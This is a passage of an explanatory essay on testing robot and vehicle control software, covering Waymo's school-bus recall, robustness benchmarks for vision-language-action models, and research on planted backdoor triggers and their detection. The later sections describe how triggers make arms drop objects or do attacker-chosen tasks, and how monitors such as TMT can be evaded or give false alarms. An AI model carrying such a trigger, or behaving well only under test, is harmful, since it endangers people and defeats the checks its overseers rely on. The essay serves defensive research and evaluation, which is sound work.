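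Waymo could test this part of the system by sending recorded scenes to assistants during their normal shifts and counting the wrong answers. It could also feed the software wrong answers in simulation and see when it acts on them. A car that never acted on a wrong answer would also have to ignore many right ones, so it would sometimes stay stuck behind a bus that had finished loading. Near children, the added safety is probably worth the delay. The software could, for instance, require a second opinion before moving past anything that might be a school bus.

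### Most known incidents came after the fix

NHTSA closed PE25013 in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, RQ26006, which opened on 6 November and covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the recall fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

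Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, citing the agency's opening document, that the total number of incidents is confidential. Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret, because the period after the fix was so much longer. About eight weeks passed from the first known event to the end of the rollout, and about 50 more passed before the query opened. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. Schools and police were also watching Waymo's cars more closely by the second period, so they may have reported incidents they would have missed earlier.

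Still, the fix was supposed to stop this behaviour, not just make it less frequent. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

Eight months without a citation is encouraging, although the summer holidays take up a good part of that time. It doesn't show that there were no violations, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and send it to the police. Austin's district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but a district without cameras would depend on drivers and bystanders to report violations.

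### The comparison with human drivers

In December 2025, Waymo also said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios. That is a low standard, because human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, and four of those passed before the Waymo car moved. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from at least 10,000 before the district installed its current system, according to School Transportation News.

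Waymo's 24 violations came in roughly the first half of a school year, when drivers as a whole would have committed about 3,500, so its cars were responsible for about 0.7% of the illegal passes. They did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Nobody outside the company can tell unless Waymo publishes how often its cars meet stopped buses. The 0.7% figure also mixes violations from before and after the fix, while Waymo's claim is about its cars after the fix.

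An average also doesn't show how faults spread. One person who ignores a stop arm doesn't affect how other people drive, but the August release put the same fault into thousands of cars within weeks. Waymo could also send a correction to every car in 12 days, which is faster than any camera or fine changes human drivers. But that speed is an advantage only when the correction covers all the causes.

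### Other routes to the same violation

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause from the recalled fault. In that fault, the software made a waiting car move because the car seemed to be blocking another vehicle. On 12 January, the car moved after a person told it that there was no school bus with active signals. A fix that keeps the car stopped for a bus with active signals can't help if the car is acting on information that there isn't one.

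The failures may also have other causes. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. The original fault could make a car pause and then drive on, but so could misreading the bus's lights. The recall's description covers only vehicles that were "stopped or stopping", so it doesn't fit a car that never slows down. Hafezizadeh didn't say whether those cases came before or after the fix.

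In November 2026, after the school bus incidents, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The two problems may be unrelated, but in both cases a car that had correctly stopped set off too soon, so tests that end when the car stops would miss them.

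For most of the incidents after the fix, the public doesn't know whether the car stopped first, whether it recognised the signals or whether an assistant was involved. It is also unclear how many of them happened before March, when the citations ended, and whether the citations ended because of a later software update. If so, the improvement is evidence for that update, not for the fix that Waymo validated in November 2025.

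## Robot arms that pass a standard benchmark and fail when the camera moves

Outsiders can't inspect Waymo's software, but anyone can download many of the models that control robot arms and rerun their tests with one thing changed. In October 2025 two research groups did this with LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for such models. Some models that had completed over 90% of its tasks failed nearly all of them once the researchers moved the camera or the objects, or changed the arm's starting position.

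### How a model moves an arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, work. In OpenVLA, an image encoder turns the camera picture into numbers, and a language model with seven billion parameters processes them together with the written instruction. The model outputs a small movement as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

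OpenVLA first learned from about 970,000 recorded movements by many kinds of robot, then from demonstrations of the tasks it would have to do. In both stages it learned to imitate the demonstrator by predicting the next action from a picture and an instruction. Newer models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 ("pi-zero"), output several movements at a time, and many also use a wrist camera and readings of the arm's position.

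### What a LIBERO score measures

Bo Liu and colleagues released the LIBERO benchmark in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. A simulated arm does household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet or two moka pots on a stove. Researchers train a model on 50 human demonstrations of each task and usually test it on 40 tasks, with 50 runs of each. The simulator counts a run as a success if the objects reach the required arrangement before time runs out, however the arm gets them there.

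Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the benchmark tests robot arms on the tasks used in training, with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

*APT* (2026), which introduces a model that scores 96.1% on LIBERO, describes the benchmark as mainly a measure of how well a model completes tasks under its training conditions. People understandably read a high score as competence, because nearly every group reported one, which made models easy to compare, and the tasks sound like useful skills. With 2,000 runs, a 97% success rate is also precise to within a percentage point, but only for the scenes in the test.

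### Moving the camera and the arm

Fei and colleagues changed the 40 tasks in seven ways. They altered the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting and the background textures. They also degraded the image with blur or fog, and rearranged the scene by adding objects or moving the target. They started with 14,000 candidate variants and removed those that all or most of their models could solve, which left 10,030.

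Moving the camera cut the π0 model's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the arm's starting pose cut it to 6.6%. UniVLA, another model, fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, fell less, from 97.1% to 59.7% with a moved camera and to 37.2% with a different starting pose. New lighting and backgrounds reduced its success rate much less. These figures were measured before the easy variants were removed. On the final set, OpenVLA-OFT scores 56.4% with a moved camera, so the filtering made the benchmark only slightly harder for that model.

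Only some of the changes are as modest as Fei and colleagues say. They tilted the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but also moved it up to twice as far away and swung it around the scene by as much as 75 degrees. The changes to the arm's pose are easier to defend as ordinary. They amount to at most about 29 degrees across all the joints, and a working arm often has to start from wherever its last job ended.

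A wrist camera helped a great deal. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera completed only 16.8% of tasks when the main camera moved. The researchers moved only the main camera, so the wrist camera's view still resembled its view in training.

Rewording the instruction lowered the models' success rates by about 25 percentage points on average, a smaller drop than most other changes caused. To find out why, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction on a group of ten tasks in which the arm puts groceries in a basket. Its success rate hardly changed. They then asked for a different item from the same scene, and the success rate fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, the arm picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

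The researchers conclude that almost all the models ignore instructions, but their results are more mixed. In another group of ten tasks, every task starts from the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. OpenVLA-OFT completed 53% of these tasks when the instructions were reworded, compared with 99% in the grocery group. This suggests that the model does use the instruction when the scene doesn't reveal the task, and that it then depends on familiar wording.

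### Moving the objects

For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They also removed the target object, and the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm moved in nearly the same way as it had with the original instruction.

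The benchmark also revealed differences between models with similar standard scores. On LIBERO, π0 scores about 94% and π0.5, the successor to π0, scores about 97%. When Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' positions, π0 completed no tasks in any of the four groups. π0.5 completed 38% in the group whose tasks share a scene and between 8% and 20% in the other three.

An average over all the changes, like an average over tasks, can hide this difference. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) notes that OpenVLA's overall LIBERO-PRO score is 0.52, although it solved none of the tests with moved objects or new tasks. A model that repeats its training movements still does well when only the objects' colours or the wording change, and those tests raise the average.

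Singh and Kanjilal also found a likely flaw in the results for new tasks. The benchmark's software can take the instruction from a file name that doesn't change with the task. The model then receives the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal, so a model that follows its instruction fails. π0.5 scores 1% on new tasks on the public leaderboard, but it scored 26% in a separate re-evaluation, posted in an online discussion, that used the correct instruction. Nobody has established which instruction each leaderboard entry used. This flaw doesn't affect the results for moved objects, because the instruction stays the same.

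Singh and Kanjilal measured how far an object has to move before a model fails by running π0.5 on the ten grocery tasks with the target shifted by set distances. The model succeeded in every run with the target in its usual place. When the target was shifted along one axis of the table, the success rate fell to 91% at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 11% at 28 cm. At 35 cm it was zero, even among the half of the runs in which the arm could still reach the object.

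### Why a memorised movement passes the test

Suppose a can stands within a centimetre of the same spot in all 50 demonstrations of a task. One model learns to find the can in the picture and reach for it. Another learns to recognise the scene and repeat the demonstrated movement. Both predict the demonstrator's actions equally well, so training doesn't favour the first. The can is in the same place in the test, so both models pass no matter how many times the test is run.

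Real models fall between these two. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success dropped almost to zero, so the models weren't just playing back a recording. π0.5's gradual decline with distance suggests that it can adjust a familiar movement within limits.

Singh and Kanjilal tested their own model, RageVLA, more directly, using its separate component that lists the objects and their positions. They gave each object on the list the position of another and left the scenes and camera images unchanged, so a model that repeated a memorised movement would still have succeeded. RageVLA's success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so it was acting on the positions it received. Few models have a list that a tester can alter in this way, but moving the objects themselves works on any model.

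### Which weaknesses remained in late 2026

The table compares two models that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 with three from the autumn of 2026. All five learned LIBERO's tasks only from its standard scenes. The newer results come from *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026); *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose model is FlowMem; and *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose model is JAM. Yu and colleagues used a sample of 1,506 variants.

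| Success on LIBERO-Plus (%) | π0 (2025) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | SimpleMemVLA (2026) | FlowMem (2026) | JAM (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 56.4 | 76.9 | 88.4 | 80.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 68.4 | 36.6 | 61.4 |
| Instruction wording | 58.8 | 79.5 | 68.6 | 82.2 | 71.7 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 90.5 | 81.7 |
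| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 88.3 | 94.2 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 84.5 |
| All variants | 53.6 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Sensitivity to the camera has shrunk the most consistently. The starting pose is still a serious weakness for some models, while reworded instructions and rearranged objects cause about as much trouble as they did for OpenVLA-OFT. The best result comes from *E0.5* (2026), whose model completed 88.8% of all variants after training on standard scenes. It completed 84.4% of the variants with a moved camera and 83.7% of those with a new starting pose. That is a large improvement in a year, but the model still fails about one time in six after either change.

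Newer models have improved on average, but their strengths differ. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) completed 77.2% of the variants with a moved camera but 53.5% with new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds, changes that most models handle well. Such gaps are hard to predict from the standard score. Yu and colleagues tested one model that scored 97.0% on LIBERO and 55.3% on LIBERO-Plus, and another that scored 96.6% and 81.1%.

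A model from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) completed 57.5% of LIBERO-PRO tasks when the objects' positions were swapped, compared with 20.8% for π0.5. It did worse than π0.5 when only the objects' appearance or the wording of the instructions changed, so a buyer should choose between them based on what will vary in the workplace. On LIBERO-Plus, changing the arm's starting pose lowered this model's success rate by 36.5 percentage points.

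LIBERO-Plus also sorts its variants into five levels of difficulty, based on how four models performed rather than on the size of the change. Fei and colleagues ran all four models on every variant. Level 1 holds the variants that all four solved, and level 5 those that none did. Leap-VLA's model completed 80.4% of the variants at level 1 and 53.3% at level 5, where all four older models had failed. Some of those earlier failures may have been bad luck, since a model that usually succeeds can fail a single run.

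*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) increases the size of each change in three steps. As the camera was shifted further, a LIBERO version of the GR00T-N1.7 model completed 63%, 46% and then 29% of its runs. Errors in the reported position of the gripper reduced success more, to 59.5%, 33.5% and 16.5%. With camera shake, success barely changed between the first two steps, from 66% to 64%, but fell to 31.5% at the third. A test that stopped at the second step would have missed that drop.

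### Training on the altered scenes

One remedy is to train a model on more varied scenes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful examples from altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The extra examples covered six of the seven kinds of change but left out the starting pose. With a new starting pose, the model's success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

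The training and test camera angles also differed by only 5 degrees, so the camera score is good evidence only that the model can handle those angles and others close to them. It shouldn't be ranked with the scores in the table, and *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) accordingly marks models trained on LIBERO-Plus when it compares results.

Singh and Kanjilal kept their training data more separate from the test. They never read LIBERO-PRO's files, and they trained RageVLA on scenes in which they had used general rules to move and turn every object. RageVLA scored 0.72 overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for π0.5. With the target 28 cm from its usual place, it still succeeded in 86.5% of runs, compared with 11% for π0.5. However, they didn't vary the objects' colours or textures in training. When LIBERO-PRO changed the objects' appearance in the longer tasks, RageVLA completed 45%, about half as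 many as π0.5.

In both projects, the models improved most on what the training varied and stayed weak on something it left out. Training on varied scenes is still worthwhile, since cameras and objects move in real kitchens and factories. But once a developer has trained a model on a list of changes, a good score on that list is weaker evidence of how the model will handle other changes.

### Limits of a list of changes

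Fei and colleagues chose their seven kinds of change after reviewing earlier test suites, so the list reflects what researchers had already thought of. It doesn't include heavier objects, slippery surfaces or a worn gripper. It would include a planted trigger only by luck, although researchers have tested such triggers on LIBERO itself.

Most of the tests also change only one thing at a time. Fei and colleagues did test pairs of changes, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each pair. It succeeded in 57.3% of runs with a moved camera, 39.1% with a new starting pose and 19.1% with both. If each change had reduced success independently, the combined rate would have been about 22%, so the two known weaknesses explain most of the drop, and any interaction between them explains only a little. The warehouse robot is a harder case because it fails only on the combination.

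Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The seven kinds of change divide into 21 finer ones, which make 210 possible pairs and 1,330 possible sets of three. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) uses a benchmark, LIBERO-MAX, that covers one useful set of combinations. It runs an altered scene twice from the same starting state, once as it is and once with an event in the middle of the task. If results differ between the two runs across many such pairs, the event is probably the cause.

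Another limit is that testers usually run each LIBERO-Plus variant only once, which is enough to estimate the success rate for a whole kind of change. With 1,599 camera variants, a score of 80% is accurate to about 2 percentage points. But the model could be failing every time from a fifth of the viewpoints, or a fifth of the time from all of them. The first would be a contextual trigger, which a user could avoid by moving the camera back, and the second would be general unreliability. *RoboSeed* (2026), which reports 80.0% over all the variants for a model that scores 96.8% on LIBERO, acknowledges that one run per variant can't show whether a result would repeat. *DIVA* (2026) repeats the whole evaluation five times, which could separate the two cases if the results were published for each variant.

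The software can also introduce unintended changes. According to *ELMO* (2026), instructions in LIBERO-Plus can contain labels for the camera or starting pose, left over from file names. That project removes the labels before testing. If a group leaves them in, the instruction changes along with the camera, so small differences between published scores may not mean much.

### Predicting failures on a physical arm

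All of the LIBERO results come from simulation. Testing a physical arm under every change would take far longer, because someone has to rearrange the room and reset the objects after each run. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method meant to predict which changes will cause failures before anyone makes them. (Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses.) RoboART needs only pictures from ordinary runs, an image editor and access to the model's internal activity.

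The tester first asks an image-editing model to alter the pictures, for example by making the lighting blue or placing a person beside the table. A second AI model checks that each edit matches the request. RoboART then passes the edited pictures through the robot's own control model and measures how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on training pictures. It flags a picture as unusual if the distance exceeds a threshold.

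RoboART bases the threshold on the arm's success rate in normal runs. If the arm succeeds in 65% of them, RoboART sets the threshold so that about 35% of normal pictures count as unusual. If 90 of 100 pictures with a raised table then exceed the threshold, RoboART predicts a 10% success rate for that condition.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions with over 500 runs on a physical arm that picks up small objects. They tested two control models under twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of table surface, four added objects, a person standing close by and a different table height. Both models had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations but succeeded in only about 65% of normal runs.

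Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, even though the demonstrations already included objects in many positions. A person beside the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter more. Over all twelve changes, its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for the other. The measured rates were themselves uncertain by about 20 points because each was based on only about 20 runs. The method is therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than for certifying a success rate.

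The predictions also helped improve one of the models. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst predicted results: blue light, a blue table surface and a different table height. After retraining, success under those changes rose to two to seven times its earlier level. It also rose to two to five times its earlier level under other colours of light and table surface, without new demonstrations for them. This is more encouraging than the LIBERO-Plus result for the starting pose, though red light resembles blue light much more than a new starting pose resembles a moved camera.

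RoboART can't detect a change that doesn't show in a picture, such as a heavier object. It uses only the first image of each run, so it would also miss problems that start later. A person still has to choose which edits to try.

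## Planted triggers in robot control models, and attempts to detect them

Someone who plants a trigger can choose one that isn't on any list of changes to test. They can also run the usual tests before releasing the model and adjust it until it passes.

A high clean score is therefore almost no evidence against tampering. Suppose one in a hundred of the models on offer has a planted trigger, and 90% of both tampered and untampered models pass a certain benchmark. One in a hundred of the models that pass is then still tampered. The score would help only if tampering usually damaged ordinary performance. With accidental triggers, a high score is at least weak evidence of safety, because nobody has arranged for the failures to fall outside the test.

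### Volkswagen, a sticker and a proof

The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's diesel emissions software, which did not use AI. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. When the software detected a test, the car ran its full emissions controls. At other times it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

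The trigger here was ordinary driving, which was absent from the official test and present almost all the time in use, like the snow in Srivastava's example. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment on board. This worked because the trigger was so common. The same method would be far less likely to expose a trigger that appears once a year.

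Two years later, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg planted a trigger in a neural network that classified traffic signs. *BadNets* (2017) reports that the network did well on ordinary test images but misread a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first work on backdoors in image classifiers and notes that such a backdoor could survive retraining for a new task. That matters for robots because many developers start from a model that somebody else trained.

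In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can find every planted trigger. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, shows how an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier. A tester who can only feed inputs to the tampered model and read its outputs has practically no chance of finding even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, as does much of internet security.

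Another of their results is that a planted trigger can stay hidden even from a tester who can read every number inside the network and all of its training data. This result applies only to certain simple networks that use randomly chosen features, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve.

The two proofs rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every model, so a clean result from any detector is evidence only against the kinds of trigger it can find. The proofs don't show that triggers in robot models are undetectable. Someone who could examine the model's workings might be able to see the first kind of backdoor, and both kinds depend on precise changes to the input, which a physical object can't easily produce.

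### Experiments on robot arms

Researchers have planted several kinds of trigger in vision-language-action models, mostly to show that it can be done. In *BadVLA* (2025), the trigger makes a robot arm fail at whatever it is doing. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025), Zhou, Xiao and colleagues describe GoBA, an attack that makes the arm do a different task from the one it was instructed to do. When a box with a toxic warning label is in view, the arm picks it up and puts it on the right-hand side of the table.

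*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) targeted a single movement, making the gripper open while the arm was carrying something. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran several published attacks on three models so that the results would be comparable. It also added a new attack, BackdoorVLA, which makes the arm carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker.

The table gives results from the simulated LIBERO tasks. The figures for GoBA without the trigger are averages over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

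| Attack | Trigger | Task success without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Coloured block, mug or stick | 93–100% (untampered model: 95–98%) | Task success falls to 0–5% |
| GoBA on π0 | Box with a toxic label | 94.9% (untampered: 94.2%) | Arm achieves the attacker's goal in 97.0% of runs |
| GoBA on OpenVLA | Box with a toxic label | 79.6% (untampered: 76.5%) | Arm achieves the attacker's goal in 58.4% of runs |
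| DropVLA | Red dot in the image | 98.5–99.2% of the untampered model's rate | Gripper opens in 98.7–99.8% of runs |
| BackdoorVLA on three models | An object plus a word in the instruction | 61–88% | Arm performs the attacker's sequence in 48–75% of runs |

Both models with the GoBA trigger scored slightly higher on ordinary tasks than their untampered versions. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but a buyer choosing by score would have picked the tampered model both times.

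The 58.4% figure for OpenVLA understates the disruption. In another 37% of runs, the arm went for the box but failed to pick it up or to put it in the right place. The task the user requested failed about 99% of the time.

Success rates for attacks like BadVLA, which aim only to make the robot fail, call for more caution. As Li and colleagues point out, these rates include failures that would have happened without the attack. This inflates the rate only slightly for a model that normally completes 97% of its tasks, but considerably for one that completes 60%. GoBA and BackdoorVLA avoid most of this problem because an arm is unlikely to perform the attacker's chosen task by accident.

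### Weaker results on physical arms

Xu and colleagues also tried their attack on a real Franka arm, with a blue cube as the trigger, and it worked in 20% of 200 runs. The cube stayed in one place, but its position in the camera image changed as the arm moved, which probably explains much of the drop from the success rate in simulation. Moving the red dot used as the trigger in simulation from the corner of the image to the centre had cut the attack's success from 99.5% to 0.5%. Li and colleagues report the same 20% for an early version of DropVLA. Several people worked on both papers, so this is probably one experiment.

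That sensitivity makes the attack less dependable, but it also makes the trigger harder to find. A tester who guessed that the trigger was a red dot but put it in the middle of the image would almost certainly have seen nothing unusual.

BackdoorVLA did better on the same type of arm, where the attacker's sequence succeeded in 50% of runs. However, the tampered model completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks, and the paper's main results don't include an untampered model for comparison. If an untampered model would have completed 90%, an ordinary functional test would have given the buyer good reason to be suspicious. The claim that a planted trigger leaves ordinary performance intact therefore has strong support in simulation but much less on physical robots.

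*STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) used a simulated four-legged robot whose trigger was the feel of the ground under its feet. After the robot crossed a patch of small stones, its planning model was supposed to start steering it towards an object that stood in for a person. In a test on recorded situations, the model behaved normally in 98.75% of those without unusual contact and switched to the harmful target in 76.25% of those with the trigger. It also ignored 92.5% of other jolts, such as bumping into a wall. A tester who varied only what the robot saw and what people told it would miss this trigger.

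### Scanning a model before anyone uses it

The largest organised attempt to find planted triggers was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started work in 2020, and Reese and colleagues' report, published in January 2026, is its final account. In each round, evaluators prepared a mix of clean and tampered models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart without access to the original training data. A company that downloads a finished model is in the same position.

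The teams developed two main methods. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is fast because it doesn't need to run the model on any input. It works best on small models, and when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trigger are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a planted trigger from the failure it causes. With an image classifier, the software takes a batch of ordinary pictures and searches for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer to all of them. It repeats the search for every answer the model can give. If one answer requires a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a planted trigger for it, and the change roughly shows what the trigger looks like. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the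 most successful approach in the programme, particularly as the models grew, but it needs much more computing.

Trigger inversion would be harder to apply to a robot arm. A sign classifier has a short list of possible answers, and the software can search for a trigger for each one. An arm produces a long series of movements, and the attacker's goal could be almost any of them. With GoBA, the arm might also make each individual movement in a normal run, so the software would need some other way to recognise that it had found something harmful.

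The programme's experience gives little reason to expect that detection methods will transfer easily to robot control models. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to adapt them significantly. Reese and colleagues consider the existing methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are so many possible inputs. Many robot models, including OpenVLA, are built around a language model.

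TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. A network can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. They complicate investigations, because finding a small change that breaks the model doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it. But a scan that turned up a natural trojan would still help make a robot safer, because it would have found an accidental contextual trigger worth fixing.

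### Watching a model while it works

A scanner has to find the trigger by itself, whereas a runtime monitor can try to stop the robot when the trigger appears. Simple filters are not enough. Li and colleagues found that the BackdoorVLA attack still had a success rate of about 75% on OpenVLA after random noise was added to the camera images. Using a language model to screen the instructions reduced the rate to 55%. Adding a protective sentence to every instruction reduced it to zero, but the arm then also failed at all its ordinary tasks.

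*TMT* (2026) presents a monitor that reads values inside the model. The model represents the camera image and the instruction as lists of numbers called tokens. Each layer in a series alters these tokens before the model produces a movement. TMT records the tokens during runs with no trigger present and trains two small networks on the recordings.

One network learns what the tokens normally look like when they enter the first layer, given what they looked like a moment earlier. The other learns to predict how the tokens will change from one layer to the next. In use, each network produces a score that rises as the model's activity departs from the normal pattern. TMT raises an alarm when either score passes a threshold based on scores from a separate set of normal runs. Training the networks doesn't require examples of the trigger.

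The main test used OpenVLA-OFT on ten long LIBERO tasks. TMT was trained on normal runs of three tasks, then monitored the arm on the other seven. Comparing this with a version trained on normal runs of all ten shows how much unfamiliar tasks affect TMT's results.

| Attack | Detected, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Detected, familiar tasks | False alarms, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
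| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.25% |

"Detected" means the share of runs with the trigger in which TMT raised an alarm, and "false alarms" means the share of normal runs in which it did. On new tasks, none of the ten methods compared with TMT detected more than 43% of the GoBA runs or 26% of the DropVLA runs. BadVLA runs were much easier to detect, and two of those methods also detected every one.

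### What the detection rates leave out

A false alarm rate of 8.57% would make TMT hard to use in practice. If an attacker's object were present in one run in 10,000, then over 10,000 runs of unfamiliar tasks TMT would raise about 857 false alarms and probably detect the one real attack. Staff who had checked the first few hundred alarms might well stop checking. TMT raised far fewer false alarms on familiar tasks, so an owner could reduce the problem by recording normal runs of every job the robot does. That is practical in a factory with a fixed routine but much less so in a home.

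The results on new tasks also depend on an earlier detection during a familiar task. The second network monitors one pair of neighbouring layers, which TMT selects only after the first network has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task. On new tasks, the first network alone detected 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs. The rates of 83.43% and 73.6% therefore apply to a robot that has already encountered the trigger during a familiar task. Protection is likely to be much weaker if the robot first encounters the trigger during an unfamiliar one.

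An alarm can also come too late. TMT took an average of 5.68 rounds to react to DropVLA, where a round is one camera reading and the batch of movements that follows. In Xu and colleagues' tests, successful attacks opened the gripper within about a hundredth of a second of simulated time, so the arm would probably have dropped whatever it was carrying before the alarm sounded. With GoBA the delay was only 0.28 rounds, and a person would usually have time to stop an arm that had just started to reach for the wrong object.

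The owner needs access to the model's internal activity, which the buyer of a closed commercial robot may not have. The owner also needs normal runs known to be free of triggers. This is hard to confirm if nobody knows what the trigger is, although a bad failure during the recordings would be a reason to investigate.

The test attacks were all published before the detector, so nobody had designed them to evade it. An attacker who knew how TMT worked might be able to train a model whose internal activity stayed close to normal. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which shows how badly a detector can do on an attack it wasn't built around. The monitor looks for a small area of the image that is causing abnormal activity, paints over it and lets the arm carry on. In the paper's tests, this cut BadVLA's average success rate from 100% to 7.0%.

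When *TMT* tested TrustVLA on new tasks, it still detected every BadVLA run, but it detected only 18% of GoBA runs and raised false alarms in 51% of normal runs. TrustVLA's designers had meant it to handle physical objects like GoBA's box. They might have got better results by adjusting it, but a buyer facing an unknown attack couldn't make that adjustment.

### A small trial on a real arm

The TMT paper also tests GoBA on a physical arm controlled by π0.5. In one recording, the instruction was to pick up a carrot and put it in a pot. With an aubergine on the table as the trigger, the arm picked up a knife instead and moved it to the middle of the workspace.

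The detector learned from normal runs of two tasks and then monitored two other tasks, with 30 runs per task. It caught every attack and raised no false alarms. At most 60 of the monitored runs were normal, so by the rule of three, the true false alarm rate could be 5% or more.

The trial was probably also too easy to show much about TMT in particular. RND, a general method from 2018 for spotting unfamiliar data, got the same perfect result, although it had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs on new tasks in simulation. Something about the physical set-up evidently made the attacks easier to detect. The result is encouraging for runtime monitors as a group, but it doesn't show which one an owner should use.

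### Removing a trigger

Once a monitor has exposed a trigger, the owner would rather repair the model than discard it. TMT did this by retraining a copy of the tampered model on matching scenes with and without the trigger. The training taught the copy to act in both versions of a scene as the original had acted when the trigger was absent.

With the trigger in view, the success rate on the ordinary task rose from 0% to 92.2% for BadVLA, from 0.4% to 94.8% for GoBA, and from 0% to 95.5% for DropVLA. Performance without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

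The method requires scenes that contain the trigger, so the owner has to know what it is. It also can't rule out a second trigger that nobody has found. Reese and colleagues reach the same conclusion for AI models in general. The repairs tested in TrojAI reduced the threat, but defenders couldn't be certain that a repaired model was clean. But Reese and colleagues also cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that repair may be practical even where perfect detection isn't.

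### Is this only a laboratory problem?

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and there seems to be no public case of a planted trigger in the learned controller of a robot or vehicle in everyday use. An attacker might not bother with one, because the trigger has to be in front of the robot at the right moment, and the highest success rate on a physical arm in Li and colleagues' tests was 50%. Someone who wanted to damage a warehouse could more easily steal a password or cut a cable. Accidental triggers, however, have already caused robotaxis to drive past school buses while children were nearby.

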